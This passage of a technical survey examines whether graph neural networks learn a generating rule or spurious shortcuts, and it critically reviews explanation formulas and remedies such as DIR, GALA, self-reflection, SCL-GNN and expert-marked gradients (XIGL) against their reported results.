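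### Formulas that match the network approximately

For networks without such restrictions, researchers have looked for formulas that agree with the network on most inputs. *Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (Köhler and Heindorf, 2024) used a description logic, a formal language for defining classes of things. For example, B ⊓ ∃to.A means "a node of type B with an edge to a node of type A".

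They attached 1,000 houses to a random graph of 10,000 nodes. In each house, the roof node has type A, the two middle nodes have type B and the two bottom nodes have type C. Nodes outside the houses have type A, B, C or D at random. The task is to predict whether a type B node belongs to a house. Their two-layer GNN had a test accuracy of 0.97.

Köhler and Heindorf ran a search program that started with short expressions, repeatedly added random conditions and kept the 10,000 best candidates at each step. In some runs the goal was to maximise the network's output on artificial graphs built from the expression. In others it was to maximise fidelity, the share of nodes on which the expression and the network give the same answer.

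| How the expression was chosen | Fidelity on test data | Highest network output |
|---|---|---|
| by network output, best three | 0.50 to 0.51 | 11.89 to 12.52 |
| by fidelity, best three | 0.97 | 0.40 to 2.67 |
| written to describe the house | 0.93 to 0.96 | −1.91 to 2.35 |

The network gave its highest outputs to graphs that did not contain a house. In the top-scoring graph, removing all edges between nodes of types B and D lowered the output from 12.52 to 5.87, a larger drop than removing any type of edge that occurs in a house. Köhler and Heindorf conclude that the network had learned spurious correlations.

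The artificial graphs show that the network departs from the rule, but the correlation is doubtful. A typical node outside the houses has at least three neighbours, each with a 40% chance of being type D, so most type-B nodes there have a D neighbour. Few type-B nodes in houses do, because only one edge connects each house to the rest of the graph. An edge from B to D in the data is therefore evidence against a house. The network's output may be high because the artificial graphs are unlike any in its training data, as were the fragments left in the tests that deleted edges. Köhler and Heindorf note that maximising the output finds outliers, while fidelity describes the network's general behaviour.

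*GRAPHTRAIL*, by Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, extracts formulas for networks that classify whole graphs. It builds these formulas from computation trees. In a network with L layers, a node's computation tree contains every walk of up to L steps from that node, and the node's final state depends only on this tree. A graph with n nodes has at most n different computation trees but can have up to 2ⁿ subgraphs, which are too many to consider as building blocks.

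The method ranks the trees by Shapley value, a measure from game theory of each player's contribution to a team. A tree's Shapley value is the average improvement in the network's performance when that tree is added to a random selection of the others. Suppose performance is −10 with no trees, −4 with tree 1 alone, −8 with tree 2 alone and −1 with both. Tree 1 adds 6 if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 6.5. The value of tree 2 is 2.5. Real graphs have too many combinations of trees to test them all, so the method estimates the values from a sample.

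A search program then combines the highest-ranked trees into a formula using "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or". It minimises the number of graphs on which the formula's output differs from the network's, plus a penalty for long formulas. Armgaan and colleagues report that their formulas match the networks significantly better than those of earlier methods for explaining a whole network.

The ranking measures performance against the true labels, so a tree that mainly causes errors would get a low value and might not appear in the formula. Different structures can also produce the same tree. For example, every node has the same tree in a ring of six grey nodes and in two separate triangles, so a formula might seem to describe a triangle when it is equally true of the ring.

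High fidelity is also weak evidence that a network follows the generating rule. That rule computes the labels, so its fidelity on a test set equals the network's accuracy. In the triangle example, the formula "the graph contains a triangle" has 99% fidelity to the red-node detector, which does not detect triangles. The formula "the graph contains a red node" has 100% fidelity, but a search that favours short formulas could return the triangle formula if red nodes took more symbols to describe. On the ten conflicting graphs alone, the triangle formula has 0% fidelity and the red-node formula still has 100%.

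## Which changes to data or training keep a network to the rule?

Suppose that in the training data, every graph with a triangle also has a red node, and no other graph has one. Four rules then fit every label: "triangle", "red node", "both" and "either". The data would be the same whichever rule had produced the labels, so a training method would give the same result in each case, and that result can match at most one of the four. Even a better training method can't identify the right rule without information from outside the data.

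In principle, two more graphs would be enough to choose among these four rules. A positive graph with a triangle but no red node rules out "red node" and "both". A negative graph with a red node but no triangle rules out "red node" and "either". The 1,000 graphs of the triangle example include five of each kind, so of the four rules, their labels fit only the triangle rule. But training can still stop at a simpler predictor that gets ten graphs wrong.

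When labels are noisy, even many conflicting examples may not be enough to identify the rule. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) proved this for graphs made of a causal part and a spurious part in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* The causal part disagrees with the label in a share α of graphs. The spurious part disagrees in a share β, which varies between environments (sources of data, such as different laboratories). Suppose α is 0.2, and β is 0.1 in one environment and 0.3 in another. If the source of each graph is known, the causal part can be identified because it disagrees in 20% of graphs in both environments. If the two sources are mixed equally and the source of each graph is unknown, each part disagrees in 20% of the graphs. Swapping the two parts' roles then gives data with the same distribution, so any learning method must fail on one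 version or the other. Knowing the source doesn't help if β is the same in every environment.

Remedies can therefore be sorted by the information they add:

| Extra information | Use for the triangle rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New labelled examples | Recoloured graphs separate colour from triangles | Somebody suspects colour |
| Several environments | Colour predicts the label better in one collection than in another | The correlation differs between collections |
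| Human marking | An expert marks the triangle's nodes as relevant | The expert knows which nodes matter |
| An assumption about the rule | If colour is irrelevant, the experimenter can delete it from the input | The assumption is true |

The non-negative weights that Morris and colleagues used belong in the last row, since they assume that adding facts never cancels a conclusion.

### Adding conflicting examples

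On a rule-generated task, new examples are easy to make because the rule determines their labels. The experimenter can copy each of the 1,000 graphs, turning any red nodes grey or, if there are none, colouring one node red. The originals and copies together contain 500 graphs with both features, 500 with only a triangle, 500 with only a red node and 500 with neither, so colour no longer predicts the label.

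A smaller share of conflicting examples may be enough. In the linear model described earlier, with a spurious feature of strength β_s and a core feature of strength β_c, the spurious feature no longer dominates learning once the share of conflicting examples reaches

c = ½ × (1 − β_c/β_s)

The necessary share of conflicting graphs is 25% when the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core feature and 45% when it is ten times as strong. Reaching 25% in the original collection would take 320 more conflicting graphs. GNNs aren't linear, so these figures only illustrate how the necessary share grows with the strength of the spurious feature.

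Chen and colleagues generated graphs of three classes in which the causal motif matched the label 80% of the time. An ordinary GNN scored 51.4% when the spurious part matched the label 90% of the time, 75.7% when it matched 70% of the time, and 77.3% when it matched 60% of the time. A reference network that they call the oracle scored 84% to 85% on all three datasets. Most of the ordinary GNN's improvement came as the spurious match fell from 90% to 70%, when the spurious part was still correlated with the label. However, the labels are noisy, so this task differs from one with an exact rule.

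Adding new examples helps only with the features that the experimenter varies. Filtering the data with a simple classifier, as Tolmachev and colleagues did, doesn't require a list of suspect features, but it weakens only the features that the classifier can use.

### DIR: swapping the rest of the graph

Wu and colleagues developed Discovering Invariant Rationales (DIR), a training method for data from a single source. It tries to create several environments artificially. It assumes that each graph consists of a rationale, which determines the label, and a remainder, which doesn't. Training has four steps:

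1. A GNN gives each edge a score. The highest-scoring edges form the rationale, and the others form the remainder. The share of edges in the rationale is fixed in advance, at 25% for the Spurious-Motif benchmark.
2. A second GNN processes both parts separately. One classifier makes a prediction ŷ_c from the rationale, and another makes a prediction ŷ_s from the remainder.
3. The method pairs each rationale with remainders from other training graphs and keeps the rationale's label. It doesn't join the two parts into a new graph, but combines their predictions as ŷ_c × σ(ŷ_s), class by class, where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.
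4. For each remainder s, it computes the average loss R_s over the rationales paired with s. Training then minimises

mean of R_s over all s + λ × variance of R_s over all s

One network might have a loss of 0.2 on a house with a tree base and 0.6 on a house with a wheel base, which gives a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.04. A second network with a loss of 0.45 on both has a higher mean but no variance. The total to be minimised is the mean plus λ times the variance. With λ = 10, the totals are 0.8 and 0.45, so the second network, whose loss doesn't depend on the base, has the lower total. With λ = 0.01, the value for Spurious-Motif, the first network does.

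The multiplication in the third step changes how much the network learns from each pairing. If the remainder suggests the right class, the combined prediction is good and the loss is small. If the remainder suggests a wrong class, the loss is larger, so the pairing has more influence on the rationale's classifier. The remainder's classifier trains on a separate loss that doesn't affect the rest of the network. After training, the network uses only ŷ_c to make predictions.

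In Spurious-Motif, the motif determines the class, and b is the probability that a training graph has the base that matches its motif. The table shows accuracy on test graphs with random bases.

| b in training | Ordinary training | DIR | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (balanced) | 43.0% | 47.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 39.7% | 45.5% | 5.8 |
| 0.7 | 38.9% | 43.4% | 4.4 |
| 0.9 | 33.6% | 39.9% | 6.3 |

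DIR gained 4 points even on balanced data, where there was no planted correlation to remove, so much of its advantage at b = 0.9 may have another cause. Its rationales also overlapped little with the motifs. With balanced data, an average of 1.3 of the five highest-ranked parts of a graph belonged to the motif, and with b = 0.9 the average was about one.

The fixed size of the rationale may be part of the problem. An average test graph has 131 edges, so the rationale contains about 33. A house has only six, so most of the rationale must come from outside the house, even if the scores rank the house's edges first. Wu and colleagues also assume that only one part of the graph qualifies as the rationale, and they acknowledge that the method may fail when the rest of the graph is of a kind that never occurred in training.

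The accuracy and the overlap do not measure how often a prediction changes when only the base changes. The rationale also does not prove what the network relies on, because the GNN that selects it has access to the whole graph. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) reports that the faithfulness of such built-in explanations varies greatly between datasets.

### When swapping strengthens the wrong feature

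Swapping works only if the first split is roughly right. Suppose the network selects the red node as the rationale and leaves the triangle in the remainder. The method then pairs red nodes with remainders from all kinds of graphs and labels every pair positive. This breaks the link between triangles and the label but keeps the one between colour and the label. Chen and colleagues prove that the same happens in their two-part graphs. If the causal part disagrees with the label in 25% of graphs and the spurious part in 15%, swapping the causal part by mistake makes it disagree in 50%, while the spurious part still disagrees in 15%.

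On a rule-generated task, the experimenter could avoid this by joining the parts into real graphs and labelling them with the rule. The swaps would then produce conflicting examples with correct labels.

Chen and colleagues tested GREA, a later method that swaps remainders as DIR does, and their own method, GALA. GALA first trains an ordinary network as an assistant. It then trains a second network to give similar internal representations to graphs that have the same label but get different predictions from the assistant. If the assistant detects red nodes, for example, GALA could match a graph that has a triangle and a red node with one that has a triangle but no red node.

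| Causal part / spurious part matches the label | Subgraph network, ordinary training | GREA | GALA | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 60% | 83.8% | 82.9% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| 80% / 70% | 83.1% | 82.7% | 83.7% | 85.4% |
| 80% / 90% | 53.4% | 50.3% | 76.4% | 84.3% |
| 70% / 90% | 38.3% | 39.0% | 72.5% | 78.4% |

The second column shows results for a network that selects a subgraph, as GREA's does, but trains without swaps. GREA did no better than this network on three of the four datasets and less than a point better on the fourth. GALA's large gains came when the spurious part predicted the label better than the causal part did. This can't happen on a noise-free rule-generated task, though a network may still rely on a spurious feature that is easier to learn. GALA also needs conflicting examples in the training data. Without them, an assistant model that detects red nodes makes no errors,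 so there are no pairs to match.

A remedy can also work for one kind of feature and fail for another. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the debiasing method of Fan and colleagues scored 50.3% on graphs of coloured digits, compared with 21.6% for ordinary training. However, it scored lower than an ordinary GNN on all four datasets in the table.

### Feeding the explanation back into the network

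The self-reflection method of Cai and colleagues starts with a trained network called GSAT. One part of GSAT scores every edge between 0 and 1, and another part predicts from the graph with its edges weighted by these scores. Self-reflection sends the weighted graph through the scoring part again and multiplies the new scores by the old ones. An edge that scores 0.9 both times ends with a weight of 0.81, and one that scores 0.5 both times ends with 0.25, so the gap between them grows from 0.4 to 0.56. This helps if the first edge belongs to the motif but makes matters worse if it belongs to the base.

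Cai and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks with a loss that penalises differences between the scores from successive rounds. However, a network that consistently selects the base also avoids this penalty. The method adds no examples, environments or markings, so any improvement must come from better use of the conflicting graphs already in the training data.

The table gives results for two versions of GSAT, based on different GNNs. Each cell shows the test accuracy followed by the Attribution AUC for edges, both in percent.

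| Network and b | GSAT | With self-reflection | With fine-tuning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, b = 0.5 | 52.7 / 78.5 | 53.4 / 80.3 | 54.1 / 84.4 |
| GIN, b = 0.9 | 44.2 / 72.0 | 44.0 / 80.5 | 42.5 / 80.1 |
| LE, b = 0.5 | 42.6 / 77.3 | 51.7 / 79.4 | 54.4 / 81.5 |
| LE, b = 0.9 | 41.3 / 72.3 | 40.8 / 74.9 | 43.5 / 73.8 |

With the strong correlation (b = 0.9), the GIN version's edge scores matched the motif much better after self-reflection, but accuracy didn't noticeably improve. The changes in accuracy were smaller than the variation between runs, so they may be noise.

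Results on real molecules were mixed. On MolBACE, the GIN version's score fell from 73.8 to 68.3 with self-reflection and to 61.8 with fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues attribute these drops to weak or absent spurious correlations in such data. On MolHIV, the score rose from 77.6 to 96.9. This increase is hard to interpret because the paper describes these figures as accuracy in one place and as AUC in another.

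### SCL-GNN: dependence without importance

Zhang and Dai look for spurious features with two measurements. The first, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), measures how strongly a node's state and the predicted class scores depend on each other statistically, and is 0 if they are independent. The second uses gradients, as in GradCAM, to measure how important the state is for the prediction. Their method, SCL-GNN, adds a loss for each node:

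max(0, HSIC − importance)

The loss penalizes states with high dependence but low importance, on the idea that they reflect spurious correlations. But a network that relies on a spurious feature may also give it high importance. If a red node's dependence and importance are both 0.9, the loss is 0 and does not penalize the use of colour. Training can also reduce the loss by making the feature more important. The loss therefore seems better suited to coincidental associations than to a strong shortcut.

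In the experiments, models classified single nodes in four real datasets. The table compares SCL-GNN, built on a GCN, with CANET, the next best method. The first figure in each cell is accuracy on test nodes from the same source as the training data, and the second is accuracy on the set furthest from that data.

| Dataset and shift | CANET | SCL-GNN |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, artificial spurious features | 96.3% / 93.9% | 97.1% / 95.0% |
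| Pubmed, artificial spurious features | 96.1% / 88.5% | 97.2% / 91.6% |
| Publications, split by year | 62.5% / 56.1% | 63.7% / 60.9% |
| Products, split by sales rank | 85.6% / 75.5% | 88.0% / 80.1% |

SCL-GNN was more accurate in every case, but the comparison doesn't include an ordinary GCN, so it doesn't show how much any of these methods improved on standard training. None of the datasets has labels computed by a known rule. Zhang and Dai compared the network's weights for spurious and clean features to check which ones it used. The spurious features had a lower median weight, but their weights varied more, so some may still have had a large effect.

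### XIGL: marking the right nodes

Younesian and colleagues add information from a person. In their method, XIGL, an expert looks at explanations of the network's predictions and marks which nodes it should and shouldn't use. For each node j, let e_j be 1 if the node is relevant and 0 if not, and let s_j be the gradient of the log-probabilities with respect to that node, summed over the classes. The training loss is

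classification loss + λ × Σ (1 − e_j) s_j² / Σ s_j²

where both sums run over all nodes. The fraction is the share of the squared gradients that falls on irrelevant nodes. If the three nodes of a triangle have gradients of 1, a red node has 3 and all others have 0, this share is 9/(3 + 9) = 0.75. Lowering the red node's gradient to 1 reduces the share to 0.25. Dividing all the gradients by ten leaves it at 0.75, so training can't avoid the penalty by shrinking every gradient equally.

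One test dataset, ER-color, is the collection of 1,000 random 50-node graphs described earlier, in which a purple or cyan node indicates the class of each training graph. The other, CPatchMNIST, consists of handwritten digits converted to graphs. Patches in two corners had a colour that matched the digit in training but random colours in testing. The table shows test accuracy over five runs, with standard deviations, when the expert's markings covered every training graph.

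| Network | ER-color, no markings | ER-color, markings | CPatchMNIST, no markings | CPatchMNIST, markings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60.4 ± 11.4 | 71.2 ± 20.7 | 26.3 ± 12.6 | 30.6 ± 2.9 |
| GIN | 52.9 ± 4.2 | 74.2 ± 21.2 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 33.4 ± 1.1 |
| GraphSAGE | 56.8 ± 14.2 | 70.5 ± 17.8 | 31.5 ± 6.9 | 30.7 ± 1.9 |
| GAT | 50.9 ± 4.2 | 74.3 ± 18.7 | 22.6 ± 3.9 | 25.3 ± 9.4 |

The averages on ER-color rose by 11 to 23 points, but results varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations near 20. Some runs may have learned the motifs almost perfectly while others stayed near chance. With five runs, GCN's gain of 10.8 points is about as large as its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for GIN, whose gain is a little over two standard errors, and for GAT, whose gain is almost three.

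On CPatchMNIST, GraphSAGE didn't improve, and no network got much more than a third of the digits right. The 0.2% accuracy for GIN without markings is strange, because a network that followed random colours should be right about 10% of the time. It may be a fraction printed as a percentage, in which case the accuracy was 20%.

Two experimental choices probably made the problem look worse than it would be in ordinary use. ER-color had an amplified colour signal, and Younesian and colleagues avoided early stopping (ending training once validation performance stops improving) because it can hide a network's reliance on a shortcut.

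### Choosing which graphs to mark

Marking every graph is expensive, so XIGL can also select a few for the expert. Younesian and colleagues started with ten marked graphs and added 100 on ER-color and 500 on CPatchMNIST, in several rounds. They compared four ways of choosing:

- at random
- the graphs whose predicted label is least certain
- the graphs whose gradients are spread most evenly over the nodes
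- the graphs whose gradients are most concentrated on a few nodes

The last strategy relies on simplicity bias. If a network has quickly learned a shortcut, its explanations should concentrate on that shortcut, so graphs with concentrated explanations would be the most useful to correct. But a network that has learned the motif may also produce concentrated explanations.

The results don't show that this last strategy, which uses explanations to choose graphs, is better than choosing them at random, although Younesian and colleagues consider it the most consistent. Averaged over the four networks, it scored 59.3% on ER-color, compared with 59.9% for random choice and 63.0% for choosing uncertain labels, with standard deviations of up to 27 points. On CPatchMNIST it scored 28.3%, compared with 28.0% for random choice and 24.3% for uncertain labels.

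### Changing the gradients but not the computation

A penalty on gradients can improve the explanation more than the network. In the example with a share of 0.75, training could leave the red node's gradient at 3 and raise the gradients of the triangle's nodes from 1 to 3. The share would fall to 9/(27 + 9) = 0.25, but the network would be as sensitive to the red node as before. The share would also be 0.25 if the red node's gradient had instead fallen to 1.

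The gradient can be zero even when the feature decides the prediction, as with the capped red-node detector. If the detector's output rises only between S = 0.25 and S = 0.75, values that no real graph has, the gradient for colour is 0 on every graph. If the output also depends very slightly on the features of the triangle's nodes, all the gradient falls on relevant nodes and the penalty is 0, but recolouring the red node still reverses the prediction. Younesian and colleagues acknowledge that correcting an explanation may not help if it doesn't reflect how the network actually makes its predictions.

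Their results suggest that the penalty changed the computation in at least some runs, because the ER-color test graphs had no purple or cyan nodes and the networks could gain accuracy only by using something else. But this test can't show that the networks stopped responding to those colours, because a network that had learned the motifs and still reacted to purple nodes would score 100% on graphs without them. To detect this, the experimenter would have to add a purple node to test graphs with the "cyan" class's motif, add a cyan node to the others, and count how many predictions change.
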